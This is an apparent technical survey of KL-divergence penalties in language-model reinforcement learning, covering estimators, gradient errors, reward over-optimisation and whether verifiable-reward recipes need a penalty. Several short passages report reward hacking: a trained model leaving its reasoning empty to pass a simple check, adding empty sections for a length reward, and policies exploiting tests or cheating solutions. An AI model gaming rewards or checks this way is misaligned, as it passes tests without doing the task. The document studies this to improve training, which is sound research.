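Some developers now use a generative reward model, a language model that judges which of two responses is better. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov studied these judges in creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026). They trained Qwen3 policies with online DPO, in which the judge compares responses from the current policy. The gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes for stories, agreed with 79% of the votes on stories outside its training set.

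With judges that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, larger policies peaked earlier. The policy with 8 billion parameters peaked around step 130 and the one with 4 billion around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end, around step 460. The 2022 result showed only a weak effect of policy size, but it measured the peak in KL divergence rather than training steps. A larger policy might peak after fewer steps but at the same KL divergence as a smaller one.

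More accurate judges were not always safer to train against. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss resist optimisation equally well. In the newer experiments, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but judges that gave only a verdict produced policies with higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight comparisons. Those policies also lost less of their rating after the peak. This advantage is uncertain because the gold judge also gives only verdicts and might share the verdict-only judges' biases. A different judge preferred the policies trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 comparisons. A high gold rating also did not mean varied writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories that a policy trained with a verdict-only judge wrote at its peak began with the same line.

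Raychev and colleagues also varied the KL coefficient in the DPO loss, using a verdict-only judge. The weakest regularisation gave the highest gold rating, so in these runs a tighter limit on KL would have reduced quality. They didn't fit a curve or suggest a safe divergence, because the surviving KL records had been smoothed and included negative values, which are impossible for a true KL divergence.

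All these experiments use a model in place of human judges. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) instead uses repeated human ratings to predict how much people will benefit when a policy optimises a given proxy. It considers only small divergences, and over-optimisation may begin at much larger ones.

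## Whether training code controls the divergence it names

The experiments on over-optimisation needed a measured KL divergence for each policy, and a KL penalty needs one at every training step. Training programs estimate it from sampled responses. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, practitioners watch the estimate during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. An estimate that is good enough for monitoring can still make a bad penalty, because training follows the penalty's gradient. Some widely used programs calculate the gradient of something other than the divergence they name.

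### Three estimators

An exact calculation would add up one term for every possible response. Even if every response had exactly 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be about $10^{470}$ of them. A program instead samples responses from the tuned model, looks up the probability of each sampled token under both models, and averages some function of the two. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three such functions. With $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ for the sampled token, they are

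$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r$$

The estimator $k_1$ is the log-likelihood ratio. It is unbiased because its average over samples from the tuned model is, by definition, the KL divergence. But it is negative whenever the tuned model gives the token a lower probability than the reference does, so a training log based on $k_1$ can show a negative divergence. The estimator $k_2$ squares the logarithm, which prevents negative values but changes the average, so $k_2$ is biased. The estimator $k_3$ adds $r - 1$ to $k_1$. This leaves the average unchanged because $r$ averages 1 under the tuned model ($\sum \pi \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi = 1$). It also ensures that $k_3$ is never negative, since $\log r \le r - 1$.

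The table applies all three to two earlier examples: the choice between two words, where the probability of one rises from 50% to 57%, and the three responses A, B and C.

| Sampled outcome | Reference | Tuned | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 0.50 | 0.57 | +0.1310 | 0.0086 | 0.0082 |
| Second word | 0.50 | 0.43 | −0.1508 | 0.0114 | 0.0120 |
| Average under the tuned model | | | 0.0098 | 0.0098 | 0.0098 |
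| Response A | 0.90 | 0.10 | −2.20 | 2.41 | 5.80 |
| Response B | 0.09 | 0.10 | +0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Response C | 0.01 | 0.80 | +4.38 | 9.60 | 3.39 |
| Average under the tuned model | | | 3.30 | 7.92 | 3.30 |

For the small shift, all three estimators have nearly the same average, but $k_1$ is far noisier. Its standard deviation is 14 times the divergence, so a developer would need about 20,000 sampled tokens for a standard error of 10% of the divergence, whereas four tokens would be enough with $k_3$. For the large shift, $k_2$ averages more than twice the true value.

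Schulman found the same pattern with pairs of normal distributions. At a true divergence of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the true value, while those of $k_2$ and $k_3$ were 1.42 times the true value, and $k_2$ was only 0.2% too high on average. At 0.5 nats, $k_2$ was 25% too high on average, and $k_1$ was only slightly noisier than $k_3$. The advantage of $k_3$ over $k_1$ is therefore largest when the two models are close.

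It also depends on applying $k_3$ to one token at a time. Over a whole response, $r$ is a product of token ratios and can become very large. For the earlier response with 1,000 choices shifted from 50% to 57%, summing $k_3$ over tokens estimates the total of about 10 nats with a standard deviation of 0.06 nats, compared with 4.4 nats for $k_1$. Applying $k_3$ to the whole-response ratio instead raises the standard deviation to about 20,000 nats.

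### Averaging over the next token

Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by using information that sampling throws away. Before a model draws a token, it has already calculated a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Their estimator uses the sampled response only to supply the preceding text, and at each position it calculates the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions:

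$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Replacing a random quantity with its average, given what is already known, is called Rao-Blackwellisation after the theorem that it cannot increase the variance. The result is unbiased and never negative. In the example with 1,000 shifted choices it would be exactly right from a single response, because the divergence is the same at every position. In real text some noise remains, since different responses lead the two models through different contexts.

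Amini and colleagues tested their estimator on a GPT-2 model that they had tuned with DPO to write positive film reviews. The test used 512 prompts, with 4,000 responses to each. The divergence was 6.76 nats. With one response per estimate, the standard deviation was 0.16 for $k_1$ and 0.11 for their estimator, about the same reduction as doubling the number of samples would give. Whole-response $k_3$ averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. It is unbiased in theory, and Amini and colleagues attribute the shortfall to numerical instability. A sample that missed the rare responses with the largest ratios would also give a low average.

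They also used the method to estimate the gradient during reinforcement learning, training 18 models with it and 18 with the ordinary estimate. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and divergence, 76% were trained with the new method. The share was 95% among those with a divergence below 5 nats. A less noisy penalty therefore seems to help training as well as measurement, at least on this small task.

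Calculating the divergence exactly over the whole vocabulary adds a modest amount of arithmetic but may need much more memory. For 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, a program has to keep 50 million probabilities per model instead of 1,000. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, propose a compromise that calculates the divergence exactly over the most likely tokens and samples one token to represent the rest.

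### Where the gradient goes wrong

The average of any estimate $k$ is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, k(y)$. Changing the parameters $\theta$ changes both how often the model writes each response and the value of $k$ for that response, so by the product rule

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta k\big]$$

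Training programs usually include only one of these terms. If the developer subtracts $\beta k$ from the reward, the program treats $k$ as a constant when differentiating and calculates only the first term. If the developer adds $\beta k$ to the loss that training minimises, the program differentiates $k$ while holding the sampled text fixed and calculates only the second.

For $k_1$ the second term vanishes. The reference model doesn't depend on $\theta$, so $\nabla_\theta k_1 = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and

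$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Subtracting $k_1$ from the reward therefore gives the full gradient of the reverse KL. If $k_1$ is added to the loss instead, its gradient averages zero and does not depend on the reference model.

Differentiating $k_3$ produces an additional term, $-r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Its average over the tuned model equals the average of $-\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the reference, which is the gradient of the forward KL. A program with $k_3$ in the loss therefore penalises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ but logs $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. With $k_3$ in the reward, the program omits the additional term and so computes the gradient of the reverse KL minus the gradient of the forward KL.

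Suppose the reference model gives two words a probability of 50% each and the tuned model writes the first word 80% of the time. The third column of the table shows the gradient with respect to the log odds of the first word. A positive number means the penalty pulls the model back towards 50%.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | In the example | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | +0.22 | Stable |
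| k1 in the loss | Zero | 0 | Sometimes unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | −0.08 | Collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL | +0.30 | Stable |

The negative number means that including $k_3$ in the reward pushes the model further from the reference. The word that has become rarer has a $k_3$ of 0.58, while the word that has become more common has a $k_3$ of only 0.10, so subtracting $k_3$ from the reward makes the rarer word even rarer.

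The last column comes from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), which tested all four combinations on language models. Two of them are standard practice. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* notes that InstructGPT used $k_1$, in the reward, while DeepSeekMath used $k_3$. DeepSeekMath also introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those with a higher reward than the group's average. PPO ordinarily trains a second network to predict the expected reward, but GRPO does not. GRPO also moved the penalty from the reward to the loss, and its popularity led many other programs to use $k_3$ in the loss.

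### The four combinations in training

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers. They used KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. In these runs, every training step used fresh responses from the current model.

With $k_1$ in the loss, the runs should have resembled training without a penalty. Qwen's did at a coefficient of 0.05, but Llama was unstable at every coefficient except 0.1, probably because the penalty's gradient averages zero but is not zero on each sample. In the two-word example, each sampled word pushes the log odds by 0.2 in one direction or 0.8 in the other, and a larger coefficient amplifies this noise. With $k_3$ in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every coefficient.

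The other two combinations trained stably, and both did better with smaller coefficients. Using $k_1$ in the reward gave better final models than using $k_3$ in the loss. At a coefficient of 0.05, Qwen's relative gain in accuracy was 6.21% on two sets of mathematics problems and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were outside its training domain. Llama's gains were 15.94% in mathematics and 3.65% in the sciences, so the results don't consistently show a larger advantage outside the training domain.

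If the missing term causes the problem, restoring it should help. Using the same estimator in both the reward and the loss supplies both terms. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen this way for 150 steps at a coefficient of 0.1. All three versions with an unbiased gradient, including $k_3$ in both places, beat $k_3$ in the loss alone. The best version was $k_1$ in the reward for mathematics and $k_3$ in both places for the sciences.

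These comparisons hold the coefficient fixed, which isn't the same as holding the restraint fixed. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the policy that a forward-KL penalty favours. Writing $R$ for the reward, it is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - R(y)}$$

with $\lambda$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. For the three responses with rewards 0, 1 and 5 and $\beta = 1$, the intended optimum writes C 56% of the time, at a reverse KL of 1.95 nats. Under the forward penalty the optimum writes C 80% of the time, at 3.17 nats. In Shah and colleagues' runs accuracy also depended on the coefficient, so part of the gap between the two methods could come from one of them restraining the model more. They measured the forward KL and the entropy of both sets of models and concluded that neither explained the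 difference. A comparison at equal measured divergence would be more convincing.

The change of direction matters a great deal to a developer who wants the penalty to limit reward errors, because forward KL penalises new behaviour only weakly. In the earlier example, when the one-in-a-million response rises to 9.5% of the output, reverse KL is 1 nat but forward KL is only about 0.1 nats, and its pull back towards the reference is a tenth as strong. A run with $k_3$ in the loss may therefore show a KL of 1 nat while the penalty does little to stop the new behaviour from spreading.

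### How much the wrong gradient matters

When two models are close, forward and reverse KL are nearly equal, and so are their gradients. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same mathematics problems with a coefficient of 0.001. At each divergence, using $k_3$ in the loss gave similar reward to using the correct gradient. Adding $k_1$ to the loss did worst, as expected, because it applies no effective penalty.

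They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the reverse KL between them, starting from a large divergence. Using the correct gradient for each token reduced the divergence over time, whereas putting $k_3$ in the loss reduced it little. The standard recipe is therefore a reasonable approximation near the reference but a poor one far from it, where a developer who relies on the penalty most needs it to work.

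$k_2$ is a biased estimate of the divergence, but it has the correct gradient when used in the loss. Differentiating it gives $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi$, the same expression that $k_1$ gives when used in the reward. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses $k_2$ for this reason and because the exponential in $k_3$ is unstable when applied to a whole response. The models in that work fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right, so a token-by-token penalty doesn't suit them. A program can therefore correctly log $k_3$ while training on $k_2$.

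### Responses from an older model

All of this assumes that the sampled responses come from the current model. Large training runs often generate responses and update parameters at the same time, so the responses come from a version that is several updates old. In that case, none of the four combinations gives an unbiased gradient for the whole response.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, with asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 and a coefficient of 0.005. Training without a penalty was unstable. $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss both stabilised it, but $k_1$ in the loss and $k_3$ in the reward did not. Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly on mathematics at asynchrony level 10, where $k_1$ in the reward again did better than $k_3$ in the loss on every evaluation. With asynchronous training, $k_1$ in the reward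 no longer gives an exactly unbiased gradient, so unbiasedness can't explain its advantage here.

A correction has reached at least one major model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its open-weight model of that name, keeps GRPO but multiplies $k_3$ by the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to its probability under the older model that sampled it:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,(r - 1 - \log r)$$

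The ratio makes up for sampling from the older model. It also contains $\theta$, so differentiating it restores the term that the loss leaves out. The $r - 1$ parts then cancel, and the gradient is

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\, \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$$

which is the reverse-KL gradient that $k_1$ gives in the reward for a single token. DeepSeek's main concern was tokens that the current model finds much less likely than the reference does. If the probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.1, then $r$ is 1,000 and uncorrected $k_3$ multiplies $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ by −999. When the current and older models agree on the token, the corrected version multiplies it by −6.9. The report says that the large weights made updates noisy and training unstable.

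The correction adjusts the probability of the current token, but the text before that token still comes from the older model, so the penalty isn't exact for whole responses. Correcting for the earlier text as well would mean multiplying the ratios of every preceding token, and that product can vary enormously. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO's use of single-token ratios for the reward likewise adds some bias but greatly reduces variance.

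### Whether a token should answer for what follows

Even a correct gradient for each token is only part of the gradient for the whole response, because an early token affects everything the model writes after it, including the divergence at later positions. If $\ell_s$ is the log-likelihood ratio of token $s$, the whole-response gradient weights token $t$ by $\sum_{s \ge t} \ell_s$, while a penalty on separate tokens weights it by $\ell_t$ alone. In Tang and Munos's imitation experiment, including the later terms lowered the divergence faster, and reducing their noise helped further.

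Zhang and Ba argue that the training of reasoning models should not penalise a token for the divergence that follows it. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, and the whole-response penalty counts all later divergence against each token, though the token did little to cause most of it. When rewards are reliable, they say, the penalty should stay in the loss and apply token by token. This contradicts the recommendation of Shah and colleagues. In their mathematics runs that used only responses from the current model, responses had at most 1,024 tokens.

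The evidence doesn't settle the disagreement. A small reasoning model scored 53.9% on a set of olympiad problems when trained with the proposed method, compared with 50.8% with GRPO. But the method also replaces the frozen reference with a moving average of the model's own recent parameters, so the gain can't be attributed to the token-level penalty alone. With this moving reference, the penalty also no longer measures divergence from the base model.

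A KL coefficient in a training recipe means little without the code. Depending on the implementation, a coefficient of 0.05 may penalise reverse KL, forward KL, or nothing. Developers can choose between these with a few settings, and Shah and colleagues list the settings that put $k_1$ in the reward for three common training libraries.

### Comparing many models on the same texts

Estimating KL from a model's own responses is expensive when there are many models to compare, because every model has to generate text and every other model has to score it. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* uses a fixed set of texts instead. Each model assigns a log-likelihood to every text, and the list of these numbers, with the model's average subtracted, becomes its position on a map. For two models $i$ and $j$, with centred log-likelihoods $q_i$ and $q_j$ on $N$ texts,

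$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} (q_{i,n} - q_{j,n})^2$$

This is half the variance of the log-likelihood ratio over the texts, closely related to $k_2$. Comparing every pair among a thousand models means 499,500 comparisons, but each model has to score the texts only once.

The approximation works when the models are close and the texts resemble the models' output. For the choice that moves from 50% to 57%, with texts drawn from the reference, it gives 0.0099 nats, and the true value is 0.0098. For the three responses it gives 0.42 nats, but the true values are 3.30 in one direction and 1.92 in the other. Response C makes up only 1% of the reference's text, so the fixed sample rarely includes the answer the tuned model gives most often. The formula is also symmetric, so it can't show whether a model has gained new behaviour or lost old behaviour.

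Within those limits, a researcher can use the map to compare the distance between a fine-tuned model and its base with the distances produced by a new random seed, a different model size, or quantisation, which stores the parameters less precisely. Applying the same approach to checkpoints of the Pythia models shows that their behaviour settled early in pre-training, although their parameters kept changing. The distance between two models' parameters is therefore an unreliable guide to how differently the models behave.

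### What a reported figure needs to state

Two papers can correctly report different KL figures for the same pair of models. Papers should give the direction as a formula that identifies both models, including the checkpoint used as the reference, because the names vary. Tang and Munos call $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ the "reverse" divergence, while most authors call it forward. Training programs may also track the divergence between the current model and the older one that generated the responses, which doesn't measure distance from the base. *DeepSeek-V3.2* uses an estimate of this divergence to discard some outdated responses.

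A KL figure also needs its unit (nats or bits, per token or per response), the average response length in tokens and the set of prompts.

Temperature, a setting that makes sampling more or less varied, changes the distributions. At a temperature of 0.5, a choice of 57% to 43% becomes 64% to 36%, while an even choice stays even. The divergence rises from 0.010 to 0.038 nats per token. If the program samples at 0.5 but calculates the probabilities at 1, the average of $k_1$ is 0.029, which matches the divergence at neither temperature. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* likewise states that $k_3$ estimates the KL only on tokens drawn from the distribution whose probabilities the program uses. Restricting sampling to the most likely tokens causes the same mismatch unless the program also applies the restriction when it calculates the probabilities.

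The estimator and the number of samples determine how much of a difference in measured KL could be noise. A complete report might state that $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the supervised model was 9.8 nats per response, with a standard error of 0.2. It would add that this was computed with the Rao-Blackwellised estimator on 500 held-out prompts, using four responses per prompt, sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, with a mean length of 1,000 tokens.

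## Whether an explicit KL penalty is still needed

Developers adopted the KL penalty when they trained language models on learned rewards, which can give high scores to bad text. Reasoning models usually learn from verifiable rewards instead, where a program compares the final answer with a known one or runs tests on the model's code. In 2025 several teams removed the penalty because they thought verifiable rewards made it unnecessary, while others found that training collapsed without it.

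### Recipes with and without the penalty

DeepSeek trained R1, its open reasoning model, with GRPO. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training objective combined the expected reward with a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the base model. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives 0.04 as GRPO's original default coefficient for this penalty.

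*DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, changes several parts of GRPO and removes the KL penalty. It argues that developers aligning a chat model want it to stay near its starting point, but a model learning long chains of reasoning can diverge a great deal, so the penalty isn't necessary. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained the same base model as DAPO, Qwen2.5-32B, using plain PPO with no KL term in the reward or the loss. They report stable training and say that simple methods scale better. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning models, says that the policy diverged substantially even with the penalty, and that keeping a copy of the reference model wasn't worth the computation it required. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced a variant of GRPO called Dr. GRPO, also drops the penalty. It argues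 that a rule-based reward stays reliable as the policy's text changes, and that training without a reference model saves memory and computation.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), which studies unusually long training runs, keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) keeps a very small penalty. Zhang and Ba use a moving average of the policy as the reference and cite reports from DeepSeek and Kimi as evidence that large training runs still commonly include a KL term.

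| Recipe | KL coefficient | Reference model | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GRPO | 0.04 | Frozen starting model | Keeps the policy near its starting point |
| *DAPO* | 0 | None | Reasoning models diverge greatly, so the limit is unnecessary |
| Hu and colleagues | 0 | None | Training is stable without it |
| *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* | 0 | None | A rule-based check stays reliable on unfamiliar text, and dropping the reference saves memory and compute |
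| *Magistral* | 0 | None | The policy diverges anyway, and the reference costs compute |
| *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* | As low as 0.0001 | Frozen starting model | Prevents collapse |
| *Scaling Up RL* | Above 0 | Recent snapshot, replaced periodically | Keeps responses varied and training stable |
| Zhang and Ba | Small, above 0 | Moving average of the policy | Prevents collapse |

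The success of a training recipe is weak evidence about any one of its parts. *DAPO* raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 30% with standard GRPO to 50%. It added five changes one at a time and credited each with between 1 and 8 percentage points, but removing the KL penalty wasn't one of the five. The result shows that a model can reach 50% without the penalty, but not how much removing it helped.

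### How much divergence a correct answer needs

One argument for dropping the penalty applies when the reward doesn't come from a learned model. On the budget view, a policy has to stay near its reference because the reward model is unreliable elsewhere. A program that checks answers doesn't become less reliable in this way on unfamiliar text. *DAPO* uses a rule-based reward because policies often exploit learned ones, and it rewrites its problems so that every answer is an integer, which is easy to check.

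Another argument for dropping the penalty is that it requires keeping a frozen copy of the model in memory and running it on every training response. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the copy takes up 64 GB at two bytes per parameter. It needs no gradients, so it uses much less memory and compute than the policy, but that is still a lot to use on a penalty that may do nothing useful.

The claim that reasoning models must move far from the base is more doubtful. Even if the base model solves a problem only once in a million attempts, filtering out its wrong answers gives perfect accuracy at a divergence of 13.8 nats, which averages 0.0014 nats per token over a 10,000-token response.

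The penalised optimum is close to this filter. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the best policy multiplies the base model's odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.04$ that factor is 72 billion, so if the base model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, the best policy solves it 98.6% of the time. (GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, which changes the effective coefficient.) The default penalty therefore reduces accuracy very little at the optimum. It may still slow training, because real updates change length, wording and layout along with accuracy, and the penalty applies to all these changes. The large divergences that developers observe measure how far ordinary training moves a model, which may be much further than accuracy requires.

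*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* adds a reason to keep at least a small penalty. Among policies that answer equally well, the penalty favours the one closest to the base model. The perfectly filtered model can't be the target when minimising reverse KL, because any policy that is sometimes wrong has an infinite divergence from it. With a positive $\beta$, the target gives wrong answers some probability, so the divergence can be finite.

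### Experiments that varied the penalty

Smaller projects have compared KL coefficients directly, and their results depend on the task. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* found that a coefficient of 0.001 scored slightly better than 0.04 on three of four measures, such as 56.3 against 53.9 for classification. Training was also less stable with the larger coefficient, and the model wrote long, often nonsensical responses for about 200 steps before it recovered. A stronger penalty should normally prevent this. The cause may have been GRPO's usual KL estimator, which can produce very large gradients for single tokens.

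*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* reports the opposite problem. Training collapsed easily without a penalty, and a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent it. Such a small coefficient may matter because GRPO gets no gradient from the reward when all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward. Only the penalty then changes the model, however small its coefficient.

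In the same project, the model learned to satisfy a simple check without doing the task, by leaving its reasoning section empty and writing only an answer. When the developers added a reward for length, it sometimes added extra empty sections. A KL coefficient of 0.0001 could hardly discourage this, because one point of reward would offset 10,000 nats of divergence.

*APO* (2025) found a trade-off in models that read both images and text. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and scored higher at most training steps on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images. With the penalty, it did worse on reasoning but consistently better on general benchmarks. A developer who tests only the trained skill would therefore miss the penalty's benefit.

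In machine translation, *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) reports that removing the penalty mainly affected length. Responses first became shorter and later longer, but most of the improvement in translation came before step 400, when responses had not yet grown much. The penalty limited verbosity but was not needed for the gains in quality.

Many tasks have no reliable check. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical proofs, using rewards based on how likely the model found a known answer. The model's written reasoning shrank to about 5 tokens. Either a larger KL coefficient or a penalty on short responses kept the reasoning longer. This leaves the model able to benefit from written reasoning, though longer reasoning is not necessarily better.

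### A weaker penalty where the base model is unsure

Developers can also vary the penalty from token to token. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, reduce it where the base model is uncertain. Despite the title, they keep nearly the full penalty where the base model is confident. They multiply the log-likelihood ratio at each token by

$$\left(\frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}\right)^{b}$$

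where $H$ is the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution, $H_{\max}$ is the highest entropy possible for that vocabulary, and $b$ is a number that the developer chooses.

Suppose the vocabulary has 16 characters and the exponent $b$ is 10. If the base model gives one character a probability of 99% and another 1%, the penalty keeps 82% of its strength. If it gives two characters 50% each, the penalty keeps only 6%. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the same even split would leave 52% of the penalty, because the uncertainty between two options is a much smaller share of the maximum possible. Developers of larger models would therefore need a larger exponent, about 43 in this case, to get the same effect.

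Vassoyan and colleagues tested the idea on addition. They trained a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step, then used reinforcement learning to extend it to eight digits. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The model's mistakes clustered at a few tokens where it had to process the extra digit, and it tended to treat the number as shorter than it was. It was less certain at these tokens than elsewhere, and any wrong choice there made the final answer wrong.

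The probability of the correct choice at these tokens often rose under the ordinary penalty, then fell back towards its original value. With the weighted penalty it rose and stayed high, and the model learned eight-digit addition much better. The advantage held across a wide range of exponents. This is good evidence that a uniform penalty can block a necessary correction, at least in a small model on a task with obvious decision points.

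The method depends on the base model being uncertain where it is likely to be wrong. Where the model is confidently wrong, the penalty stays strong even though the policy needs to change, a weakness that Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge. The method could also make cheating easier, because if the base model gives similar probabilities to solving a problem and exploiting its tests, the weighted penalty does little to discourage either.

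### How small updates add up

Removing the KL penalty does not remove every restraint. PPO and GRPO also discourage large changes within one round of training. In each round the current policy generates responses, and the program then updates the parameters while comparing the new policy with the one that generated them. For a sampled token, let $\rho$ be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under that older one. With $\hat{A}$ for the advantage, a measure of how much better than average the response was, the program maximises

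$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

If $\hat{A}$ is positive, this expression stops increasing once $\rho$ passes $1 + \varepsilon$, so it no longer pushes that token's probability up. Updates for other tokens can still raise that probability, so the limit is not strict.

With the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to about 0.012 in one round, while a token that starts at 0.9 has effectively no upper limit, since 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. *DAPO* argued that this holds back rare but useful reasoning steps, and raised $\varepsilon$ for increases to 0.28.

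Each round starts from the previous round's policy, so the limits compound. A token whose probability starts at 0.01 and rises by 20% every round reaches 0.06 after 10 rounds and 0.95 after 25. If there is only one alternative token, the divergences of the 25 rounds add up to about 0.25 nats, but the final policy's divergence from the first is 4.2 nats.

The same happens across a whole model. For a small change $\delta$ in the parameters, Zhang and Ba give the standard approximation

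$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} F\, \delta$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the model's outputs are to each parameter. Doubling the change quadruples the divergence. If $F$ stays roughly constant, $n$ equal steps in the same direction produce $n^2$ times the divergence of one step, while steps in unrelated directions produce about $n$ times as much. A thousand updates of 0.0001 nats each could therefore end anywhere from 0.1 to 100 nats from the start, or even closer if they cancel out. The PPO runs of Gao and colleagues, whose divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, were near the upper end.

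Hu and colleagues used even less explicit restraint. They updated the policy once for each batch of responses, so the new and old policies were identical when the program calculated the gradient. Every $\rho$ was therefore exactly 1, and clipping had no effect. A learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and large batches of 128 prompts, with 64 responses to each, kept each change small.

A verifiable reward also slows drift once the model has solved its training problems, because prompts that it always answers correctly produce no reward gradient. *DAPO* found that such prompts became more common during training and replaced them with prompts that the model sometimes got wrong. This speeds up learning but removes the check on drift.

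An explicit penalty can limit the total divergence, but with the small coefficients in common use, a policy can still diverge substantially. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses idealised training with exact gradients, in which the penalised objective never decreases. Since training starts with no divergence, $\beta$ times the KL can't exceed the reward gained. With rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence is therefore at most $1/\beta$, or 25 nats at a coefficient of 0.04 and 1,000 nats at 0.001.

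### References that move

*Scaling Up RL* found that a KL penalty was more reliable than *DAPO*'s changes at keeping responses varied. But as training went on, the penalty increasingly dominated the loss and the policy almost stopped changing. Periodically replacing the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy and resetting the optimiser's internal averages let the model improve again.

Each time the reference model is replaced, the measured divergence returns to zero, so the penalty limits only movement since the last replacement. Suppose the rewards are normally distributed and each stage moves the policy 2 nats along the path that gives the highest expected reward for a given KL. After five stages, the measured KL has never exceeded 2 nats, but the final policy is 50 nats from the original model. Measuring the total divergence requires keeping the original model and comparing the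 policy with it.

A reset also carries any existing problems into the new reference model. In theory, the penalised optimum keeps the reference model's ratio of honest to cheating solutions among those that pass. If cheating has become more common by the time of the reset, the penalty then helps to preserve that increase.

Zhang and Ba move the reference gradually. Its parameters follow the policy's through

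$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \eta\, \theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-\eta)\, \theta$$

In the paper's tests, $\eta = 0.99$ worked best, with an update every 10 training steps. At that rate, the original parameters still make up 37% of the reference after 1,000 steps. The method needs no more memory than a frozen reference, because the moving average replaces it.

They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions with a search engine. Standard GRPO averaged 31.2% across seven test sets, and the moving reference alone raised this to 34.8%. Adding their more exact KL estimator raised it to as much as 42.5%, so the estimator accounted for most of the gain. They also report that when they updated all the model's parameters, training collapsed without a small KL penalty. Hu and colleagues also updated all parameters but saw no collapse without a penalty, which suggests that the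 need for one depends on the rest of the training setup.

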